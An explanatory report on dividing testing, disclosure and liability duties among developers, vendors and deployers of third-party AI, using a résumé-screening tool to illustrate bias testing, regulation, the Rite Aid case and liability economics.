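# How responsibility should divide between developers and deployers of third-party AI

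## Who builds, who sells and who uses a third-party AI system

Third-party AI is artificial intelligence that an organisation uses but did not build. Most organisations that use AI get it this way. For example, a bank may license a credit-scoring tool, a hospital a diagnostic tool, and an employer a program that sorts job applications. Some of these tools make or influence consequential decisions, those that affect a person's access to work, housing, credit, health care or a similar good. When such a decision goes wrong, at least two organisations were involved, and law and contract must settle which of them should have tested the tool, which should have warned the other, and which pays.

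The developer, which EU law calls the provider, builds an AI model or tool and makes it available to others. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model or tool in its own decisions or services. Often a vendor sells the finished tool to the deployer, and the vendor may have built the underlying model or licensed it from another developer. That model may be general-purpose, such as a large language model, which customers can put to many uses its developer did not choose.

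*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) is an early paper on the problem, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI. It uses a list of seven supply arrangements from researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies. These range from a company building a system for itself with its own staff and data to a developer selling code that the buyer uses to train a model. The arrangement largely determines who can repair a fault. A firm that has bought direct access to a model can retrain it on its own data, but a firm whose software only sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API) cannot correct errors inside it.

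### One résumé, three companies

One of Brown's examples is a recruitment chain of three companies. Similarly, an employer with 200 applicants for a job might buy a résumé-screening tool from a vendor, and the tool might call a general-purpose model made by a third company.

An applicant uploads a résumé. The vendor's software extracts the text and adds a prompt, a written instruction such as to rate the candidate's experience against the job description. It sends both to the model through an API, and the model returns a rating. The vendor's software combines the rating with other signals, such as years in a similar post, and converts the result into a score out of 100. The employer sees a ranked list and has set a cut-off of 70. A recruiter reads the résumés that score above 70, and nobody reads the rest unless the employer has decided that someone should.

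Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, reviewed research and regulation on hiring tools and compared what vendors and deployers control with what they cannot see. Applied to the example, and with the model's developer added, the comparison comes out roughly like this:

| Party | What it decides | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
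|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, the model's general behaviour, terms of use | Its own data and test results, and potentially the requests that reach its service | The job, the cut-off, whom the employer hires |
| Vendor | Product design, the prompt, which model to call, how ratings become scores | Its own code, and scores across its customers | The model's training data, each employer's use of the scores, often the applicants' race or sex |
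| Employer | Whether to buy, the job description, the cut-off, the amount of human review | Its applicants and its hires | The vendor's scoring method, the model's training and testing |

These distinctions are less clear in real contracts. A vendor may ship the tool with a default cut-off that most customers never change, which makes it hard to call the cut-off the employer's decision. Developers can also sometimes find out how their models are used. Brown points out that an API lets a developer prohibit certain uses and monitor actual ones. But a general-purpose model may be part of hundreds of products, and a developer can monitor for prohibited uses without understanding each customer's hiring process.

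### What each party is missing

Neither the developer nor the deployer knows both the model and how it is used. In the example, the developer could find out whether its model gives lower ratings to résumés with career gaps, but it does not know that this employer rejects everyone who scores below 70. The employer knows whom it rejected but cannot open the tool to learn why. The vendor understands more of the whole system than either, but it depends on the developer for the model and on the employer for the results.

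Contracts follow the same pattern. The employer has a contract with the vendor, and the vendor has one with the model's developer, but the employer and the developer may have no dealings with each other. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon", from earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues, for firms' limited view of the chain beyond their contractual partners.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why deployers may not learn about risks from their suppliers. Suppliers may keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. They may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several firms' components interact, and appear only once the deployer puts the system to use. Disclosure can help when suppliers withhold information, but it does little about risks that no supplier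 has noticed.

Sharma and Molamohammadi emphasize that a résumé parser, a ranking algorithm and an employer's threshold may each look unbiased in isolation but discriminate in combination. They also argue that no single party could audit the whole system even if all of them cooperated, which seems too strong. Their evidence is a literature review and a reading of three regulatory regimes, with no test of a working system. Their own main remedy is an audit of the complete system, which presupposes that somebody can carry one out if the parties cooperate. The more modest claim that, under usual conditions, no party can audit the whole system alone is well supported.

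The parties' interests make it harder to divide responsibility between them. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* reports on a meeting about this question that the research programme AI Singapore convened with participants from industry, government and academia. Developers want to protect their trade secrets and sell their models without taking on much liability for what customers do with them. Deployers want to avoid answering for things outside their control. Regulators often deal directly with the deployer, who then has to ask the developer for information and may ask for more than it needs where the rules are vague.

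Courts faced a version of this problem before AI. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held that a carmaker could not sell a car without running ordinary tests on its components. Brown cites the case because neither the buyer nor the local dealer knew much about how the car was made. By that reasoning, the vendor that assembles the screening tool should test the model it builds in. The model developer's responsibility is less clear. Participants in the Singapore roundtable compared developers to both component makers and raw material suppliers. The component comparison fits better where the developer's design choices shape the final product and only the developer knows the model's flaws than where the model is close to a commodity or anyone can inspect it.

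### Three things to divide

"Responsibility" in these debates covers three things. The first is the duty to act before harm occurs, by testing the tool, managing its risks, arranging human review and monitoring results. The second is the duty to inform others, such as the next firm in the chain, the applicant or a regulator. The third is liability after harm, which determines who compensates the injured person or pays a penalty. Legislatures often assign each of these to a different party.

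The EU AI Act, for example, classes recruitment tools as high-risk. By Sharma and Molamohammadi's account, it requires providers to use representative data, document their sources, manage risks and put the tool through a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements). The employer must ensure human oversight, monitor outcomes and tell applicants that AI screens them. Compensation for defective products comes under a different law, the revised Product Liability Directive. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that this directive extends strict liability (liability without proof of fault) to manufacturers of defective components and software. So a company's duties under the AI Act are not a guide to what it may owe in damages. A rejected applicant would also more naturally turn to discrimination law than to product liability.

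Duties can also be split between companies when one of them changes its role. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) summarises Article 25 of the AI Act, under which a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. If the employer in the example did either, it would take on the provider's duties. The vendor would no longer count as the provider, but it would still have to cooperate with the employer and supply the necessary information and technical assistance. Article 25 also requires a provider and each of its component suppliers to agree in writing what information and help the supplier will give.

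American law has placed more responsibility on the employer. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute against employment discrimination, makes employers liable for discriminatory selection even when they bought the tool they used. New York City's Local Law 144 likewise requires employers, but not vendors, to obtain a bias audit. In *Mobley v. Workday*, however, applicants sued the vendor itself.

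### Measuring a difference between groups

Much of the law on hiring tools concerns disparate impact, which occurs when a selection practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The Supreme Court recognised the theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had required applicants to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the requirements disqualified Black applicants at a higher rate and were not significantly related to job performance.

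Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out the three steps of a claim. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. An employer that bought its tool may need the vendor's help with every step, since the vendor knows how the tool scores applicants, what evidence ties the scores to job performance and what other settings exist.

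The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Say the 200 applicants in the example are 100 men and 100 women, and that 50 men and 40 women score above the cut-off:

- Selection rate for men: 50 / 100 = 0.50
- Selection rate for women: 40 / 100 = 0.40
- Impact ratio for women: 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

The four-fifths rule compares this ratio with 0.8. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the Guidelines as they appeared in the federal code (EEOC, 2024), a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, their term for disparate impact, and a ratio above it generally does not. The ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, and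 with one fewer woman selected it would be 0.78.

Under the Guidelines, a difference too small to bring the ratio below 0.8 can still matter if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not matter if the numbers are small, so 0.8 is not the border between legal and illegal. If the tool had no underlying tendency to favour either sex, a gap of ten percentage points or more between the selection rates of 100 men and 100 women would still appear about 15 per cent of the time. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, it would appear less than once in 100,000 trials, although the ratio is 0.8 in both cases. For employers with few applicants, the Guidelines let enforcers consider how the same procedure performed in similar circumstances elsewhere. The vendor is the party most likely to hold that evidence, though it may not have the customer demographic data it would need.

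The ratio also depends on choices that the tool's maker does not control. If the employer raises the cut-off from 70 to 85, and 20 men and 12 women now pass, the ratio falls to 0.6. If the cut-off were 50, and 80 men and 74 women passed, the ratio would be about 0.93. The model, the prompt and the scores are the same at every cut-off. A vendor could truthfully report a ratio above 0.8 at one cut-off while its customer produced a much lower one at another, and each would have some grounds for blaming the other.

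The federal standing of these rules is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow for liability based on effects alone and push employers towards race-based decisions. The Office would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, listed rescinding the Guidelines among the EEOC's planned actions, but noted that the agency's agenda does not change existing law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had since gone to the White House for review.

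Employers still have reasons to measure unintentional bias in their hiring tests. Lawyers and economists interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) said that the DOJ opinion is not legally binding and cannot shield an employer from private lawsuits or state enforcement. Labour economists also said that fewer new clients had sought broad audits of their employment practices in recent years.

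Even so, hiring has the longest regulatory record for judging how to divide duties. Anyone with the data can count how many applicants advance, and the Guidelines directed employers to keep such records by race and sex decades before language models existed. The EU and New York have since assigned duties for the same kind of tool in quite different ways, so their approaches can be compared. Sharma and Molamohammadi call hiring the best documented and most actively regulated case of a structure that also appears in health care, finance, education and criminal justice.

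## What a deployer can find out about a model it buys

An employer that buys a résumé-screening tool can learn about it from what the developer and vendor publish, from its own queries to the model, from trials on its own cases, and from outcomes after launch. The sources that reveal most about the employer's own hiring tend to come late. The employer can read the documentation before buying, but it sees outcomes only after the tool has rejected applicants.

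### Published documentation

Documentation is the easiest source to use, and for some facts it is the only one. An employer cannot reliably work out from queries what text the developer trained the model on, or which groups the developer's tests included. Good documentation also lists known weaknesses and unsuitable uses. But it cannot list faults that nobody looked for, and the developer's documentation describes the model without the vendor's prompt or the employer's cut-off.

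Developers vary widely in how much they publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products, on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

Some of the fall comes from changes in the measurement. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including the two lowest scorers. But some companies did disclose less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

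For a deployer, the most serious gaps are in what companies disclose about training data and evaluation. Companies publish many test results, but often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a model trained on the test questions may do worse on new ones. Companies that sell mainly to businesses were more open, perhaps because their customers ask more questions, and three of them (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) ranked highest. However, an employer buying a screening tool often has no say in which model the vendor uses.

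The Index counts only public information. The non-profit Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* describes a shift towards private disclosure by model providers. A large bank might get test results under a confidentiality agreement. A firm with 200 applicants and no contract with the developer will probably get what is on the developer's website, plus whatever the law requires its suppliers to disclose.

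### Queries to the model

If the vendor allows it, the employer can send the tool test résumés and compare the scores. One useful method is the paired test, in which the employer submits the same résumé twice with one detail changed and checks whether the score changes. Economists have long sent such pairs to real employers to measure discrimination by human recruiters.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this test on 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings and invented pairs of candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender. One candidate in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, answering yes or no to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

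GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted the White names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. Since only one of the models dates from 2023, the study is stronger evidence that models differ than that bias changed direction across the industry. Still, an employer that relied on the older finding would now be looking for bias towards White names, when most of the later models favoured Black names.

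The result also depends on what the tester asks the model to do. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills but different signals of gender and ethnicity. Five models estimated a salary, recommended jobs and wrote a short rationale for each version. Every model estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by an average of 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. Yet most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested had favoured women when deciding whom to call.

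Those two results do not directly contradict each other, because the studies used different résumés and mostly different models. Keita and colleagues also described men and women in different words, such as "decisive" and "empathetic". When they held the wording fixed on 300 résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four prompted to act as a senior HR expert. So an employer that checks a tool's interview recommendations cannot assume that its salary suggestions are equally fair, or unfair in the same direction.

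Paired tests reveal only the effects of details that the tester thinks to vary. A tool that marks down career gaps might give the same treatment to résumés that differ only in the applicant's sex and still select fewer women, if women who apply are more likely than men to have such gaps. The employer could run paired tests on career gaps too, but it would first have to suspect that they matter.

Contracts can also hinder testing. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their models through an API. Six had terms that restricted benchmarking or barred competitive uses broadly enough to discourage outside testing. Such terms seem unlikely to be aimed at an employer checking its own purchase, but a consultant who compares many products has more reason to worry.

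### Trials on the deployer's own cases

Before launch, an employer can run the tool on last year's applications, or alongside its recruiters for a few months without acting on the scores. Either trial tests the prompt, the job description and the planned cut-off together. It can show that the software garbles a common local résumé format, or that the cut-off excludes most of one group.

Simpler tests can mislead badly. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender, along with instructions not to discriminate. Without details about the employer, four models with downloadable weights showed racial gaps of about 2 percentage points or less. They then added the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details,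 one model's gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates.

Three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when given the same details. Asking them to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates brought it back. A vendor that tested its product with a bare prompt could therefore honestly report almost no bias to a customer whose own settings produced a lot of it. These experiments mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, so a real deployment might behave differently.

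In a trial, employers often have only past hiring decisions to compare the tool's scores with. If earlier recruiters undervalued some applicants, a tool that repeats their mistakes will look accurate.

### Outcomes after launch

After launch, the employer can record who applied, who passed and whom it hired, by race and sex where it has the data. These figures reflect the whole hiring process, including recruiters' decisions to override the tool, so they can reveal a disparity that doesn't appear when each component is tested separately. They do not identify which component caused it.

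The employer can learn much less about mistaken rejections from outcomes, because it sees how its hires perform but not how the people below the cut-off would have done. It could interview a random sample of low scorers and compare them with the rest. That takes recruiters' time, and an employer that bought the tool to save time may not want to do it.

### How many applicants a test needs

Many employers have too few applicants to learn much from selection rates. In the earlier example, the tool selected 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The standard error, a measure of how much such a gap would vary by chance from one sample to another, is:

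√(0.50 × 0.50 / 100 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 100) = 0.07

The gap of 0.10 is about 1.4 standard errors. It would have to reach 1.96 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so the employer cannot rule out chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 24-point advantage for men to a 4-point advantage for women.

A small sample can also make a biased tool look acceptable. Suppose the tool really does favour men by ten points. With 100 applicants in each group, the employer would get a statistically significant result only about 30 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap, known as 80 per cent power, it would need:

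(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 0.10² ≈ 385 applicants per group

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level and 0.84 to the 80 per cent power. The number rises steeply when the gap is smaller or the job more selective:

| Selection rates | Impact ratio | Applicants needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.80 | 385 |
| 50% and 45% | 0.90 | about 1,560 |
| 50% and 48% | 0.96 | about 9,800 |
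| 10% and 8% | 0.80 | about 3,200 |
| 5% and 4% | 0.80 | about 6,700 |

These figures are for groups of equal size. If one applicant in ten belongs to the smaller group, detecting the gap between 50 and 40 per cent takes about 2,100 applicants in total, instead of 770.

Few small employers receive that many applications for comparable jobs, but a vendor with 40 customers like the one in the example would have 4,000 men and 4,000 women. The vendor should compare men and women within each customer before combining the results, because pooling the raw figures can produce a disparity that no single customer has. Say one customer hires warehouse staff and passes 80 per cent of its 90 male and 10 female applicants, while another hires office staff and passes 20 per cent of its 10 male and 90 female applicants. Pooled, 74 of 100 men and 26 of 100 women pass, an impact ratio of 0.35, even though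 each customer passes men and women at the same rate. Some vendors, however, have refused to share audit data at all.

Paired tests avoid much of the problem, because the employer can invent as many candidates as it likes and each pair differs in only one respect. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in 94 per cent of pairs. In the other 1,396 pairs, it favoured the White name 953 times and the other name 443 times. With answers that consistent, about 1,000 pairs would be enough to detect the 2.12-point gap with 80 per cent power. To detect the same gap with real applicants and selection rates near 50 per cent, the employer would need about 8,700 people in each group.

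A small employer can sensibly run paired tests itself and ask the vendor for selection rates across many customers. Neither replaces the other, because the invented applicants in paired tests lack the differences in work history found among real applicants.

### Updates that make old tests stale

All of these tests measure the tool as it was on the day it was tested. A vendor can later switch to a different model, and the developer can change the model without changing its name. Developers can also change what surrounds the model, such as safety filters, hidden instructions, or the routing that determines which version answers a request.

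Abraham and Bucknall call such changes "silent updates" when nobody discloses them. All nine developers they examined offered dated or numbered versions of their models, but only five documented a version that customers could pin, so that their software keeps requesting that exact version. Only two published a central list of which version each general name currently pointed to. DeepSeek, for example, kept using the name "deepseek-chat" from May 2024 while pointing it to several underlying models in turn.

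Abraham and Bucknall found that no developer gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in its published safety tests. They worked from public documents and ordinary API access, so they could not measure how often developers changed their models without notice.

Direct evidence of unannounced changes is harder to interpret. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual trial in which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test, and the version it wrote the next day failed a security test. The paper suggests that a silent change in the infrastructure caused the difference, but it could also be random, since a language model may answer the same request differently each time.

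Announced updates can matter just as much. On Gao and colleagues' figures, a vendor that moved from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini would have gone from a 2.12-point advantage for White names to a 0.61-point advantage for Black names. An employer that needs two years to collect 385 applicants per group may end up pooling results from several models. It can at least ask the vendor to pin a version, give notice of changes and rerun a fixed set of paired résumés after each change. Pinning does not necessarily freeze the filters and routing around the model, so the employer should repeat the test from time to time even if the vendor announces no change.

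### How much testing deployers do

American hospitals provide some of the best figures on this question. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2024 survey to which 51 per cent of non-federal acute care hospitals responded. Of the hospitals that responded, 1,587 used predictive AI, such as models that estimate a patient's risk of readmission. They were asked what share of their models they had evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system.

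Eighty-two per cent of the hospitals had evaluated at least some models for accuracy, and 74 per cent had done so for bias. Fewer had evaluated all or most of their models, 71 per cent for accuracy and 57 per cent for bias. These figures probably overstate the testing, because hospitals reported on themselves and "evaluated" could cover anything from a careful study to a quick check. On bias, 21 per cent said they did not know. The survey also did not separate bought models from those developed in-house. Eighty per cent of the hospitals used models from their electronic records supplier, but half also used models they had developed themselves.

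Among hospitals that belong to a larger system, 76 per cent had tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 62 per cent for bias, compared with 41 and 31 per cent of independent hospitals. A 2025 research brief from the University of Minnesota reported a similar pattern in earlier data. Paige Nong, who led that research, said that hospitals with fewer resources were buying models "off the shelf" that might not suit local patients. These hospitals also tend to have fewer patients on whom to test a model, so a uniform duty to test would be hardest for them to meet.

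In April 2026 three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance for banks with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They accept that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but still describe validation by the bank or an outside party as an important part of managing the product's risk. The bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance, and keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes.

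However, the guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also excluded generative AI, including large language models, and agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the supervisor of national banks, said the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of both. So the guidance gives even large banks no specific instructions for validating a language model they buy.

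### Who can fix a fault

A deployer may find a fault that it cannot repair. The employer in the example can lower its cut-off, have recruiters read more résumés or stop using the tool. If the vendor lets it edit the prompt, it can also instruct the model to ignore race and sex. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. In realistic settings they found gaps of up to 12 points, all despite these instructions.

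The researchers instead changed the model's internal calculations. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers separately averaged the activations for texts about Black and White candidates, and the difference between the averages gave them a direction associated with race. They did the same for gender. Then, while the model screened résumés, they moved each activation to the midpoint between the two groups along those directions.

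This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case, and usually to under 1 point. It also worked when the résumé signalled race only through a college affiliation, which removing names would not hide. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

The method needs access to the model's activations, which an ordinary API does not provide, so the researchers could apply it only to models with downloadable weights. The developer of a closed model could use it, and so could a vendor that runs an open model on its own servers. A vendor that can reach the model only through an API can still switch to another model or give the model's rating less weight in the final score. The vendor therefore has more ways to fix the tool than the employer does, even when it cannot change the model.

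### Human review

Employers often rely on a recruiter to catch an AI hiring tool's mistakes. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the researcher Kyra Wilson cites a survey in which 80 per cent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such review works by analysing 1,526 screening rounds by 528 people. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates. Four candidates were qualified, two of them White and the other two both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, so participants who rejected that candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. Participants chose once without AI and then with simulated recommendations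 that had different degrees of bias.

For high-paid jobs, people without AI help picked a White majority 49 per cent of the time. Reviewers with AI help did so 90 per cent of the time when the AI recommended only White candidates and 9 per cent of the time when it recommended only non-White candidates, so they corrected only a little of this extreme bias. The researchers also simulated a moderate bias, based on how real models had ranked similar résumés. About 74 per cent of those recommendations favoured White candidates, and reviewers picked a White majority 75 per cent of the time, correcting none of the bias.

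The participants were recruited online and made hypothetical choices under time pressure, and professional recruiters might do better. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference, though that analysis was exploratory. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor sometimes followed them. Taking an unconscious bias test beforehand seemed to shift some choices by about 13 per cent, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

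Reading the model's explanation may not help either. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning of models that had shown biased results and found no mention of race or gender. This included 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. A recruiter who sees one plausible explanation at a time cannot notice the pattern. In the screening example, recruiters also never see the applicants the tool wrongly rejected. Human review is therefore a poor substitute for testing by the vendor or developer, though it would help more if recruiters also saw selection rates and a sample of rejected applicants.

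### What Rite Aid did not check

In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out what it thought the drugstore chain Rite Aid should have done as a deployer of facial recognition. Rite Aid had bought the technology and used it in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. Staff uploaded photographs to a watchlist, and the system alerted employees when a customer seemed to match. According to the FTC's complaint, false matches led staff to follow customers, search them, order them out or call the police.

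The FTC alleged that Rite Aid never asked its first vendor whether anyone had tested the system for accuracy. The vendor disclaimed any warranty of accuracy and any responsibility for false identifications. Rite Aid later knew that false matches were a problem, yet it did not ask its second vendor for test results. It also did not consider whether errors would fall more heavily on customers of a particular race or sex. The FTC said in its press release that false matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian communities than in mainly White ones.

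Other failures were entirely within Rite Aid's control. One vendor had warned that the system needed good photographs, but stores regularly uploaded blurry ones. Training barely mentioned false matches, and the company did not track them. Counting alerts by image and store would have exposed some of the errors. In one five-day period the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single image, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. After staff in the Bronx uploaded another image, it set off more than 1,000 alerts over several months, 99 per cent of them around Los Angeles.

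Rite Aid could have made all these checks without seeing the vendors' code. The proposed settlement barred it for five years from using facial recognition for security. It would need solid proof that any later biometric system was accurate before launching it, and would have to shut the system down if it had reason to believe inaccuracies were contributing to a risk of harm to customers.

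## Arguments and economic models for who should bear the cost of harm

Rite Aid's first vendor had disclaimed all responsibility for false identifications, so it had little to lose if the system was inaccurate. A rule that made vendors share the cost of those errors would have given it a financial reason to test the system. Liability rules therefore determine whether an injured person gets compensation and also affect who tries to prevent the injury.

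The two main standards are strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, a party pays for harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Courts may decide what was reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat that sailed without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court still found that the tug's owner had breached its duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo.

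### Four positions

**The developer should pay.** A developer can fix a fault once for all its customers. If a hiring model marks down applicants with career gaps, its developer can retrain it, while 500 employers would each have to work around the problem. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic studies tend to find developers the "least-cost avoiders", the parties that can prevent harm most cheaply, and infers that they should carry more of the liability. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, argues for a no-fault rule for physical injuries, but would apply it to both manufacturers and deployers.

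If only the developer pays for harm, the deployer has less reason to be careful. An employer could set a reckless cut-off and leave the developer to pay for the results. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024) warn that a larger share of liability can make a manufacturer invest more in safety but may also slow the spread of the technology. This is a weaker objection, since a tool that sells only because someone else bears its harms may not be worth spreading.

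One argument for making the deployer pay is that it chooses what the tool is for. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told the US government that regulators should focus on operators because they "make the most important decisions about how their algorithms impact society". It was writing about oversight, but the same reasoning supports liability. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, quoted the comment in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) but concluded that developers and deployers should both be accountable.

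However, a deployer often cannot find or fix a model's faults. If it has to pay for them, it may use the tool less, sometimes where that doesn't help. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models a US health-care rule that makes physicians liable if they rely on a tool that works less well for disadvantaged patients and give those patients the wrong treatment as a result. Physicians may respond by using the tool less for the patients the rule was meant to protect, while still using it for everyone else.

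BSA, a trade association for software companies, holds that **developers and deployers should each answer for what they control**. In BSA's *How Shared Responsibilities Keep AI Accountability Aligned With Innovation*, Craig Albright supports a duty of care for both, but opposes strict liability and product liability because they can punish a company that did nothing wrong. He argues that it makes no sense to hold an egg vendor liable if a bakery undercooks its pies and customers fall ill.

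BSA's members stand to benefit from that conclusion, but academics have reached similar ones. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats an AI system as a stack of layers, from computing hardware to records of what the system did, and assigns liability for a failed layer to whoever controls it. A deployer would not be responsible for layers it cannot control, even if it were recorded as the system's owner. *Product liability for defective AI* (Buiten, 2024) similarly proposes defining a product defect according to how much control and awareness of risk the producer and the user each have.

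The egg analogy works because bakers know that eggs need cooking and can tell when a pie is done. An employer has no such test for a screening model. If the eggs contained a poison that baking does not destroy, few people would excuse the vendor. BSA's approach also fails when harm comes only from the combination of parts, because every company can show that it managed its own part properly and the rejected applicant goes uncompensated.

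In *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) propose closing liability gaps by reversing the burden of proof. Every party would be presumed liable unless it could show that it owed no duty of care. Elsewhere in the paper, they require a party to prove that it had no control whatsoever, which would be much harder. Each liable party would pay in proportion to its influence on what happened.

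Suppose a self-learning drone swerves to avoid a passenger aircraft and crashes into someone on the ground. The drone did what it was designed to do, and nobody was obviously negligent. One view is that we should still look for responsibility among those who could have planned for such an event or who benefited from flying the drone.

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) proposes a narrower version, with joint liability for AI systems that keep changing in response to users' data. Developers could not pass this liability down the supply chain by contract, and could avoid it only by disclosing enough about what went into the system.

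Custers and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal could discourage innovation and lead to disputes over shares. The most serious problem seems to be that it could reward ignorance, since a company that knows little about a system can more easily deny having controlled it. An employer that ran its own bias tests, for example, would create evidence against itself. Custers and colleagues suggest compulsory training, awareness campaigns and clear policies, but it might help more if courts held missing records against whoever should have kept them. *Acting with AI* (2026) similarly argues that missing evidence is not neutral when the developer or deployer controlled the logs.

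They also saw support for their approach in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system caused their harm. The EU abandoned that proposal in early 2025.

### A worked example

Economists compare liability rules by the precautions each party would take under them. The standard framework comes from Steven Shavell's work on accident law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises it as holding that liability should fall on whoever can reduce expected harm at the lowest cost. When several parties can reduce that harm, those with nothing at stake will tend to do too little.

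Suppose a screening tool has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm worth 1,000. The developer can test it for 25, which cuts the chance by 4 percentage points. The deployer can monitor it for 18, which cuts the chance by 3 points. The total expected cost is the cost of precautions plus the expected harm:

- No care: 0.10 × 1,000 = 100
- Testing only: 25 + 0.06 × 1,000 = 85
- Monitoring only: 18 + 0.07 × 1,000 = 88
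- Both: 25 + 18 + 0.03 × 1,000 = 73

The best outcome is for both parties to take care, but neither will if the law imposes strict liability and splits it equally between them. Testing would cost the developer 25 and reduce expected harm by 40, but the developer would save only half of that reduction, 20. Monitoring would cost the deployer 18 and reduce expected harm by 30, but the deployer would save only 15. The total therefore stays at 100.

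No split of liability would make both testing and monitoring pay. Testing pays for the developer only if it bears more than 62.5 per cent of the liability, and monitoring pays for the deployer only if it bears more than 60 per cent. Together, those shares exceed 100 per cent.

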